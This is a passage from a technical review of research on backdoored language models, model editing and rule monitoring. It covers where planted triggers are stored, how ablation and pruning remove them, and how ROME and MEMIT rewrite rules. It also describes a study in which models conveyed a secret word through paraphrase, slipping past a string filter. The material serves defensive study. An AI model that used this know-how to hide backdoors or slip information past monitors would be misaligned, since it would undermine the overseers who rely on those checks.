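| Weights that changed most | Attention outputs, mostly in upper layers | MLP inputs, in all layers |
| Layers whose MLP the rule needs | 11 to 13 | 8 to 19 |
| Groups to restore before the rule disappears | 10 | 5 |

According to the preprint, each comment has a distinct circuit based on attention, while the structural conditions share a diffuse one. The layer counts do little to support this, since they average 11.7 for the comments and 12 for the structural conditions. A layer counted if removing its MLP lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. That is about a twentieth of the success rate for a rule that works 91 per cent of the time, but more than a quarter for the two structural rules that worked only 17.5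 per cent of the time in this test. The count may therefore miss layers that matter to those two rules. The test also removed only MLPs, although the comment rules had mainly changed attention weights.

These conditions also may not be very structural. Four of the five add a fixed name or line of code, which a model could recognise as a string. Only the numbers written as sums have no constant wording. The field's labels are inconsistent too. The preprint uses "semantic" for its comments and "syntactic" for its code changes, whereas *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactic" for conditions on surface wording.

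However, the models do not seem to have learned the structural conditions as strings. One model, trained only on renamed variables, gave the planted response to them 58 per cent of the time and to the other four changes, which were not in its training, 42 to 50 per cent of the time. The preprint infers that the model reacts to any odd-looking code. This assumes that ordinary code would trigger the response no more than 2 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from the models trained on comments. A model trained only on numbers written as sums responded to every kind of change 45 to 49 per cent of the time, but it would also do so if it responded to about half of all code, odd-looking or not.

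### Why a diffuse rule can be easier to remove

The researchers removed the rules by switching off the add-on matrices that had changed most. The five structural rules supposedly occupied more of the network than the three comment rules, but all five had disappeared with 5 of the 80 groups off, while the comment rules still worked 50, 65 and 87.5 per cent of the time. With 10 groups off, no comment rule worked more than 2.5 per cent of the time.

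Weaker learning could explain this. Suppose 20 parts of a network push equally towards a response, which appears if the pushes add up to at least 4. For a well-learned rule each push is 0.5, for a total of 10, and for a poorly learned one it is 0.25, for a total of 5. Removing 5 parts leaves the poorly learned rule with 3.75, so it fails. The well-learned rule starts further above the threshold and fails only after 13 parts are removed, even though both rules are distributed over the same 20 parts.

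This is why the hypothesis compares only rules that a model follows equally well, which rules out comparing rates of 91 and 31 per cent. A fairer test would switch off groups in the models that the researchers trained on one structural rule at a time, with more examples. The rules worked 83 per cent of the time on average in those models, so the test would show whether structural rules are still easier to remove when the model follows them more reliably.

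The number of rules may also matter. A comment triggered another comment's response only 0.3 per cent of the time, so the model had learned three separate rules. The structural conditions triggered one another's responses 23 per cent of the time, nearly as often as their own (29 per cent), partly because some of them shared a response. Five groups may therefore have been enough to remove what was effectively one merged rule, whereas ten groups had to cover the three comment rules.

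The counts are also rough, because the published results for the comment rules go up in steps of five groups. When the researchers switched off whole layers instead, the structural rules again reached zero first, after five layers compared with ten for the comment rules. But the three comment rules had already fallen below 5 per cent after one, three and four layers, so switching off the last six layers removed only the last few per cent.

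In experiments on BERT, an older and smaller language model, a word condition was also easier to remove than a grammatical one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, compared several ways of removing rules that make a sentiment classifier give the wrong label. One rule, which applied when an inserted word appeared, worked 99.7 per cent of the time. Another, a structural rule that applied when a sentence followed a set grammatical pattern, worked 94.2 per cent of the time. These two rules were therefore almost equally strong.

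After a method that prunes suspicious attention heads was applied, the word rule still worked 17 per cent of the time and the grammatical rule 35 per cent. The method targets heads that focus on a single token, so it is better suited to removing rules triggered by a word. But a more general pruning method also weakened the word rule more, leaving it working 26 per cent of the time against 36 per cent for the grammatical rule. Some of the grammatical rule's remaining effect may be ordinary error, because sentences forced into an unusual pattern are harder to classify.

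### Words, phrases and sentences

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in BERT models with a single-word trigger, the top 1 per cent of heads attend to that word far more than to others. Jin and colleagues note that a sentence trigger spreads attention over more tokens. For a trigger based on input length, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that the tokens around and after the length limit contributed most to the prediction, rather than any single word, though this is only a correlation.

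A head may attend to a word without being needed to produce the planted response. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged each head's output over prompts that met the rule's condition. They ranked the heads by how much this average output raised the probability of the planted response to an ordinary prompt. They then set the outputs of the top heads to zero and counted how often the planted response still appeared. The table gives each rule's success rate in per cent.

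| Model and condition | Intact | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, word | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, sentence | 100 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, phrase | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, word | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sentence | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, phrase | 100 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |

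The paper's headline claim is that removing 32 heads, about 3 per cent of the total, eliminates over 90 per cent of the behaviour. This holds for two of the six rules, the word and sentence rules in Llama. In Llama, removing 8 heads is enough to halve the strength of the word rule, and removing 16 is enough for the sentence rule, as the hypothesis would predict. But the phrase rule, whose condition is a short fixed string, keeps more than two thirds of its strength after all 32 heads are removed. In Qwen, the sentence rule is the easiest to remove.

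These comparisons vary the behaviour as well as the condition. The sentence made the model mislabel news stories, the phrase made it refuse ordinary requests, and the word made it answer harmful ones. A model may have more ways to refuse than to mislabel a story. The word rules were also weaker to begin with, at 76 and 79 per cent, so they may have been easier to disrupt.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the 32 heads into one vector and subtracted it from the residual stream in one layer at the last token of the prompt. At the best layer, this cut Llama's phrase rule from 100 to 4.7 per cent, whereas removing the heads left it at 69.5. Vectors from randomly chosen heads had little effect. A single direction can therefore control a rule even if the rule survives removal of the heads used to compute it. Other parts of the model presumably write along the same direction,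 and subtracting a fixed vector can cancel their contributions too. In Qwen the method worked less well on two of the three rules, and the word rule fell only from 79 to 56 per cent.

### A phrase that switches the language

The most detailed map of a planted rule comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models. Its developers planted harmless rules during the original training rather than fine-tuning. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German.

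Lasnier and colleagues compared each real phrase with fake Latin phrases inside the same model, which avoids the problem they see in comparing a planted model with a clean one. They identified the ten heads that responded most to the real phrase and the ten that mattered most when the context was ordinary text in the target language. The two sets shared three to six heads across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Measured as shared heads divided by all heads in either set, the overlap was 0.18 to 0.43, whereas chance would give less than 0.01. The planted rule therefore runs partly on heads the model already used to choose a language.

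Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French rule through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the phrase's nine tokens at the position of the last one. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20 to 25 per cent. The signal then stays at that position until the MLP in the last layer converts it into higher logits for French words. This conversion accounts for about 63 per cent of the effect.

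Kulumba and colleagues replaced the vector at that one position with its value from a run in which common English words replaced the phrase. This removed about 95 per cent of the effect, whichever layer they chose. That is bound to happen in the last layer. But when they replaced the vector after layer 15, later layers could still have rebuilt the signal from the phrase's other tokens, as they largely did for the word ban in Qwen, and they did not. The rule is therefore local to one token position, although many heads assemble it.

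Probes trained to tell French from English missed the signal between layers 17 and 26, classifying the text as English even though the model was about to write French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that normally separates the languages. They also found that this direction is poorly defined in the same layers, so it remains uncertain whether the two are at right angles, but the causal result doesn't depend on this.

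Probes can also make the opposite error and find features that have no influence. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same models. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream that each detected the phrase almost perfectly. Removing the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French continuations from 82 to 3 per cent. Removing one attention feature that detected the phrase perfectly had no such effect. This fits the map, because earlier layers have already written the signal into the residual stream, and a component in layer 15 may only be reacting to it.

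Removing features can also disable a rule even when adding them does not trigger it. Adding one residual-stream feature to ordinary English prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time. For German, removing features at the same layer stopped the model from switching languages, but adding them produced almost no German. Antoun and colleagues point out that German made up less than 1 per cent of the training data.

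### Spare copies

A rule about a fixed phrase can also have several copies in the network. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a certain phrase came first. The weight changes in the early layers revealed a word from the phrase. But after Khilar reset all the weights that contained this trace of the phrase, the rule still worked 97 per cent of the time. In one model, the trace remained after the rule had stopped working. Information in the weights, like information in the activations, can therefore be readable without being used.

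Resetting any four neighbouring layers did not remove the rule either. The rule stopped working only when Khilar reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because the rule is tied to a fixed string, yet removing it requires resetting many layers.

Planted rules appear more local when measured by neurons than by layers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) removed 0.1 per cent of the neurons in six models. This reduced planted behaviours by more than 95 per cent, while the models kept about 97 per cent of their ordinary performance. The neuron and layer results are compatible if a rule depends on a few neurons in each of many layers. However, they come from different models and rules, and nobody has counted both neurons and layers for the same rule in the same model.

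### The condition the model learns

Researchers choose the examples used in fine-tuning, but the model may learn a different condition from the one they intended. The training data for Gaperon's French rule contained three Latin words in only one order, but the model learned to react to them in almost any order. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the sixth, the full reversal, worked 70 per cent of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens, which breaks up the words, left only 12 per cent of prompts favouring French.

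Other models are more sensitive to word order. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), swapping the two words of a planted name greatly weakened the response, but replacing one of them with a similar word still triggered it some of the time. The code models trained on fixed comments responded to plain-English paraphrases 14.5 to 22 per cent of the time and to ordinary code about 2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also found that words other than the planted one could produce the planted behaviour.

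A model may therefore respond partly to meaning when researchers have defined the rule by a string, and a rule they define by structure may depend only on whether the input is unusual. Before comparing removal counts, an experimenter would need to test each model on near misses, such as reordered words, synonyms and unrelated but unusual inputs, to find out which kind of rule it has learned.

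## Changing a rule inside the model

Engineers can remove a planted rule just by disrupting it, but to change a rule they have to make the model follow the new version everywhere and otherwise behave as before. They could retrain the model on new examples. Researchers have also looked for ways to rewrite only a small, chosen set of weights. They developed most of these methods for single facts, such as which city a landmark is in. The methods assume that the model stores such facts locally, so applying them to rules also tests whether it stores rules locally.

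### Rewriting one association

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the subject tokens, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activations at one layer and one token position, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovered.

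Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of its name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could hold any fact.

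Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one such MLP as a store of associations. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value v is what the MLP outputs there. To make the key k* return a new value v*, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C records which directions keys usually occupy, estimated from Wikipedia text. Gradient descent finds a v* that leads the model to the new answer. For any other key k, the output changes by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by

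s(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The factor s is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. A subject with s = 0.3 receives 30 per cent of the change, even if the engineer didn't intend it. Paraphrases of the prompt usually pick up the edit because they contain the same name and so produce nearly the same key.

A ROME edit is therefore a token-keyed rule, whatever knowledge it is meant to change. ROME averages the key k* over random texts placed before the name so that the edit works in any context. This is useful for facts but a drawback for relational rules. If a hospital wants to withdraw Dr Osei's access to Ms Varga's results, an edit keyed to "Varga" applies no matter who is asking. The new value could in principle include "not Dr Osei" for later layers to compare with the person asking, but nothing in the method favors such a value unless the engineer adds prompts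 from other doctors.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. Let K₀ and M₀ be the keys and values already in the matrix, and K₁ and M₁ the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error on old and new associations together, which gives the update

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − W₀K₁

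R is the gap between the outputs the engineer wants and the current ones. C₀ represents the old keys and includes a multiplier that sets how strongly the update protects them. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT balances it against preserving the old ones. For a single new key k₁, MEMIT's update makes only a share t / (1 + t) of the desired change, where t = k₁ᵀC₀⁻¹k₁. The share is 80 per cent if t is 4 and 20 per cent if t is 0.25. The value of t is small when k₁ points in a direction that many old keys already use.

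MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, which in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, are layers 3 to 8. The update to the first layer is meant to make a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last makes all the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and 89.7 per cent when the question was paraphrased. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent, whereas applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced it to 0.9 per cent. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when researchers applied MEMIT to one fact after another, answers about neighbouring facts steadily got worse.

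The update formula assumes that the trained weights W₀ are the best least-squares fit to the old associations, and that the old keys resemble a random sample of ordinary inputs. It also assumes that a piece of knowledge is a link between two vectors at one token position. This describes a fact such as the Space Needle's location fairly naturally, but it fits a mathematical rule less well, because the model has to apply the rule to numbers it may never have seen together.

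### One rule in three forms

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested such edits on 200 rules from mathematics and physics. Each rule comes as a formula, a description in words and a worked example, with a false version for the edit to install. For instance, the geometric mean of two numbers is √(a × b), so the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12. The edit changes the rule to √(a + b), which gives 5.

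In causal tracing on the true rules, the effects were strongest at the last token of the rule's name, but the layers differed between forms.

| Model | Formula and description | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

The experimenters therefore used MEMIT's method to edit the model in two places. They wrote the new formula and description into the early layers with one shared update, and the new instance into the middle layers with another.

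GPT-J had only partly learned the true rule for the geometric mean. Before the edit, it gave the formula as a × b for one prompt and answered 156 for 12 and 13. After the edit, it gave √(a + b) for two differently worded prompts and described the mean as the square root of the sum. For 12 and 13, it calculated √25 = 5. This is correct under the new rule, but 5 was also the answer in the instance that the experimenters had written into the model. The numbers 4 and 45 would be a better test, since the new rule gives 7 and the true rule gives about 13.4.

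As a side effect, the edit also made the model start writing about the geometric mean when prompted for the formula for the arithmetic mean. Both names end in "mean", so their keys are probably similar, which would put s(k) well above zero. The model still gave the correct formula for the area of a circle.

A second example shows that a model can apply a new rule without being able to state it reliably. The experimenters changed the law of refraction, n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂, in GPT-J by replacing the multiplications with subtractions. The model then answered a calculation with 0.2, as the new rule requires. But when asked for the formula with a reworded prompt, it produced a garbled equation.

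Averaged over the four models, the two-site edit scored 13.9 percentage points higher on instances and 50.2 points higher on consistency across the three forms than putting the new rule in the prompt, which was the best alternative on both measures. The advantage on instances ranged from 2.6 points for Llama 3 to 28.3 for GPT-J.

These comparisons favour the two-site edit because it used all three forms of each rule, while the alternatives used one form at a time. In a separate experiment on two models, Wang and colleagues wrote all three forms into the same block of layers. The table gives scores in per cent.

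| Method | Qwen2: instances | Qwen2: consistency | Llama 3: instances | Llama 3: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one form at a time | 39.9 | 19.6 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| Prompt, one form at a time | 50.6 | 29.1 | 38.6 | 28.0 |
| All three forms in the same layers | 50.6 | 82.5 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
| Two-site edit | 64.6 | 87.6 | 41.2 | 45.9 |

Most of the gain in consistency comes from supplying all three forms. In Qwen2, this raised the score by 63 points over MEMIT, and using two sites added only 5 more. Using two sites helped more on instances, adding 14 points in Qwen2 and 6 in Llama 3. The particular layers may not explain this gain, because the two-site edit changes two groups of layers and so may have more capacity to store the change. Swapping the sites, with instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones, would test whether the particular layers matter.

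The two-site edit also scored only between 34 and 52 per cent on prompts whose answers should have stayed the same, slightly better than MEMIT. Without scores for the unedited models, it is unclear how much of the shortfall the edit caused. After the edit, Llama 3 gave the new answer to the prompts it targeted only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the rule was in the prompt.

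### Stored twice, or used at different times?

Wang and colleagues infer that the model stores the forms of a rule in different layers. The effect for instances peaks at a position where the model can't be doing the arithmetic they require. In the published tracing prompt for an instance, "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", the peak is at the last token of "geometric mean". The numbers come after that token, so the vector there contains no information about them. This counts against the alternative explanation that the model stores the rule once and that instances peak in later layers because they require arithmetic.

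The need for arithmetic could still explain the later peak indirectly. Later positions have to get information about the rule from the vector at "mean". The model might read the operation in an early layer when it writes a formula, but in a later one when it works out an instance, because it has to process the numbers before it can use the operation. Restoring the vector long before the model reads it would help less, because attention could bring in noise again from the corrupted word "geometric". A single stored rule could therefore produce both peaks.

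This explanation works best if the experimenters restored the whole vector, as their formula indicates. But they also describe the tracing as focused on MLPs. If they restored only MLP outputs, the later peak would be better evidence that the middle layers add something instance-specific.

The failure of edits to spread from one form of a rule to another also seems to suggest that the forms are stored separately, though it could have another explanation. MEMIT scored 23 to 40 per cent on instances across the four models, which is roughly what we would expect if, of every three edits, only the one that used an instance helped. But an edit to a formula may only teach the model to write "√(a + b)" after certain prompts, without affecting whatever it uses to calculate. The edit would then fail to spread even if the original rule were stored in one place.

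Ablation could separate the two explanations. If the model stores the rule once, in the early layers, removing those layers' MLP outputs at the word "mean" should damage both formulas and instances. If it stores the rule twice, removing them should damage formulas but have little effect on instances, and removing the middle layers' outputs should do the reverse. A control prompt such as "The square root of the product of 16 and 9 is" would show how much of any damage is to arithmetic in general.

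### Whether the location of knowledge helps an editor

The two-site edit relies on tracing to choose its layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this strategy on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range in which ROME and MEMIT can successfully edit them. For each fact and layer, the researchers compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. Layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect.

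Tracing had little variation to explain in this test, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left much more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

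Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer held the original knowledge. The same limit applies to the rule-editing study, because the edit could work well at both sites even if neither stores the rule.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the value of localization depends on what researchers look for. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the parts that extract an answer and format it. The model may use other parts to extract the same fact when the question is worded differently. Guo and colleagues instead targeted the MLPs that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fastest.

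They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The main methods for choosing parts all selected the same number of parameters. When they switched to multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way.

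The lookup edits were also harder to undo. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, models edited at the places chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63 per cent of the edited facts about the other half, compared with about 20 per cent for models with lookup edits. Probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing, so those edits had changed the answer without removing the old information.

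This advantage is clearest for individual athletes. When the experimenters changed every player of one sport to golf, most methods worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for individual athletes, because in the other tasks the facts were too easy or too hard to relearn after every kind of edit. An athlete's sport is an association with a name, and nobody has shown that a relational rule has lookup layers that an engineer could edit in the same way.

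Some researchers edit a model without first locating the rule. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements in GPT-2 XL at a software library's default layer, using the last token of the phrase describing the action as the key. That choice of layer is defensible given Hase and colleagues' results. But a moral judgement often depends on who does something to whom, and an edit keyed to the action may change the judgement regardless of who is involved.

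### Training that makes storage local

Developers can train a model to keep certain knowledge in a place they choose, instead of searching the finished model for a rule. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights each training example can change. Developers can later delete the chosen region to remove what the model learned there. The method worked even when applied to only a limited part of the relevant data.

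Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking in a research programme run by Anthropic. In one experiment, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to make its knowledge of biology removable. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Training then treated three kinds of text differently:

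- On text labelled as biology, only the reserved weights could change.
- On some of the other text, the reserved weights were off, so the model learned to manage without them.
- On the remaining text, which counted as unlabelled, all the weights could change as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. It took only 50 steps for a model that had been trained normally and then made to unlearn biology.

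The method also works when some labels are missing. The researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories, with weights reserved for Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text's effect had leaked into the other weights. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those weights too.

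Selective gradient masking needs about 5 to 6 per cent more computing power to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues point out that their models are small and that they measured prediction error, not performance on dangerous tasks. A user could also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge that the model already has into selected experts. It freezes attention and the other shared parts, trains the selected experts on hazardous text, and prevents the router from using them on ordinary text. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts then decays because training no longer reinforces it.

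These methods localize knowledge in a small share of the neurons, heads or experts, though in selective gradient masking that share extends through every layer. They depend on labels for which text belongs to the target, and text is easier to label for Spanish or biology than for a relational rule. Under the rule that clinicians see only their own patients' results, for example, permitted and forbidden requests can differ only in the names. Developers might be able to route refusal behavior into reserved weights, but the ability to match doctors with patients is useful for many other tasks and would probably have to stay in the shared weights.

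Forcing most of a model's weights to zero, as Gao and colleagues did at OpenAI, makes storage local without labels. The circuits in their models are small, but a change to a circuit can spread through its parts' other connections, so the number of those connections also matters to anyone editing the model. Gao and colleagues counted them for three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

| Rule | Parts counted | Connections to the rest of the network |
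|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the matching quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Close one or two brackets | 6 channels | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable holds a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The quotation-mark rule uses only 9 of the 41 connections its four parts have, so changing these parts could affect other behaviour too. The bracket count leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the researchers considered redundant and that have another 1,217 connections. The variable rule is the closest to a relational one, because the model has to link a name to the type assigned to it earlier. It needs two attention heads in successive layers and has fewer outside connections than the bracket rule. In these models, a rule that relates two items can therefore be about as local as a rule about form.

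*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable function, far more than in ordinary models. It also says that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Someone who understands a weight's function in one task would still need to check its role in other tasks before editing it.

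The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ordinary ones. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. They changed the channel for quotation type in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the ordinary model, where the probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments altered activations during a run, so neither permanently changed a rule.

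### Choosing and testing an edit

Before changing any weights, an engineer should try stating the new rule in the prompt, in several forms, because this was the strongest alternative in the rule-editing study. If prompting fails, or the rule must hold without a prompt, the next step depends on what determines the verdict. The table applies this to the hospital assistant's six rules.

| Rule | Change to try | Test most likely to reveal a failure |
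|---|---|---|
| Never print a name | Block or penalise its tokens at the output | Other spellings, and similar names that should stay allowed |
| JSON, under 50 words | Fine-tune on varied answers, or amplify heads that already track brackets well | Deep nesting, and answers close to the limit |
| Only clinicians see lab results | Fine-tune on examples that vary the role and the type of record separately | A clerk asking for lab results, and a clerk asking for bills |
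| Own patients only | Correct the list of who treats whom, and give it to the model with each request | The same doctor with another patient, and the same patient with another doctor |
| No rival sponsor's file | Correct the record of opened files | The same request after different histories |
| Visitors' replies independent of diagnosis | Remove the diagnosis from the input | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the diagnosis |

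For the rules about patients and sponsors, the facts change more often than the rule, so it makes sense to keep those facts outside the weights. Removing the diagnosis from the record is safer than editing the model because the reply can't depend on information the model never receives. However, other parts of the record may still hint at the diagnosis.

If an edit to the weights is still necessary, it should cover every form of the rule that users will rely on, including specific instances, and the engineer should hold back other examples for testing. Tracing can suggest which layer to edit, but the engineer also needs to try the same edit at several other layers, and can then choose the layer that gives the best results on the held-back examples.

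Tests on paraphrases should change the type of question as well as its wording, since Guo and colleagues found that edits could look successful until they were tested with multiple-choice questions. Tests on instances need numbers or people for which the old and new rules give different results and neither result matches a memorised answer, as with 4 and 45 for the edited geometric mean.

To check for side effects, the engineer should compare the model before and after the edit on closely related rules, such as the one for the arithmetic mean, and on a broad sample of unrelated requests. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests gets a worse answer, the edit probably harms fewer than 1 per cent of such requests. That sample would easily miss harm confined to a few related rules, so those need separate tests. If the edit is meant to remove information permanently, the engineer can also retrain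 the model on half of what it should have forgotten and see whether the other half returns. Engineers who make several edits should repeat the tests for earlier edits after each new one, because a later edit can undo them.

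## Watching whether a rule is kept

Tests before release cover only the requests an engineer thought to try, so a hospital would also want to check its assistant while people are using it. A monitor is a program that blocks a reply or alerts someone when the assistant appears to break a rule. The simplest monitors read only the output text. Others read the model's activations, keep a history of the assistant's actions, or compare several runs. The table shows the minimum a monitor needs to tell whether the assistant has kept each of the hospital's six rules.

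| Rule | What settles it | What the monitor must look up |
|---|---|---|
| Never print a name | The output text | Nothing |
| JSON, under 50 words | The output text | Nothing |
| Only clinicians see lab results | The output text | The asker's role |
| Own patients only | The output text | Who is asking, and who treats the patient |
| No rival sponsor's file | The history of actions | Which sponsors compete |
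| Visitors' replies independent of diagnosis | Several runs compared | Which parts of the record give the diagnosis |

Checking the rule about own patients requires more facts than checking the name ban, but no deeper access to the model. If the login system identifies Dr Osei and the hospital keeps a list of who treats whom, the monitor can check a reply about Ms Varga's blood test with one lookup.

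Activations don't appear in the table because what the assistant disclosed, and to whom, doesn't depend on how the network produced it. Activations are useful for estimating things a monitor can't look up, such as what the requester is trying to obtain, and they are available before the model writes anything.

### What a string filter settles

A filter for a banned name blocks any reply that contains the name. Because it checks only the text, it works the same way whether the model follows the ban using a single direction or using the 28 attention heads that help suppress a forbidden answer in Llama 2. It is just as reliable if the model ignores the ban.

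The filter makes mistakes only when the string is a proxy for what the hospital cares about. If the patient's name is Rose, a filter that ignores case also blocks "her temperature rose overnight", and even a case-sensitive filter blocks directions to the Rose Garden. If the assistant writes 5,000 replies a day and one in 100 uses the word in another sense, the filter blocks 50 harmless replies daily.

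Paraphrase causes the opposite mistake. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, so a string filter would have passed them all. But when the secret was "violin", one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Each model then read pairs of its own stories and had to choose the one written with a given secret. The highest-scoring model chose correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. DeepSeek V3.2 matched 78 per cent of its own stories, but Claude Opus 4.6, a better reader, matched 87 per cent of them.

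A stricter instruction to avoid every theme associated with the word did not make the stories neutral. Three of the models steered so far from the secret that the reader chose the wrong story about three times in four. A hospital that wants to protect a patient's identity, not just keep a particular string out of the text, therefore needs a monitor that can judge meaning.

### A probe for privacy requests

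In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) built such a monitor from a model's activations. In their main scenario, an assistant talks to an insurance agent about a patient's claim. The assistant may discuss the policy, the latest hospital visit and current conditions, but not the rest of the patient's record.

For a single request, the monitor is a linear probe. It takes one layer's residual stream vector a at the last token of the prompt and computes the score w · a, using learned weights w. If the score reaches a threshold, the monitor blocks the request before the model answers.

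For a conversation, the monitor adds up the changes from turn to turn:

C(t) = w · (a₁ − a₀) + w · (a₂ − a₁) + … + w · (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)

Here aₖ is the vector after turn k, and this probe has its own weights because it is trained on such changes. The intermediate vectors cancel, leaving w · (aₜ − a₀). The score measures how far the activations have moved in a suspicious direction since the start, so two conversations that end at the same point get the same score regardless of the turns in between.

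The single-request probe classified nearly all test cases correctly in all but the first few layers of three models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. The conversation probe detected every attack in the insurance scenario within three turns. A harder test used 450 hostile and 450 harmless conversations in which no single turn revealed the purpose. Accuracy on this test passed 80 per cent after three turns and peaked above 90 per cent.

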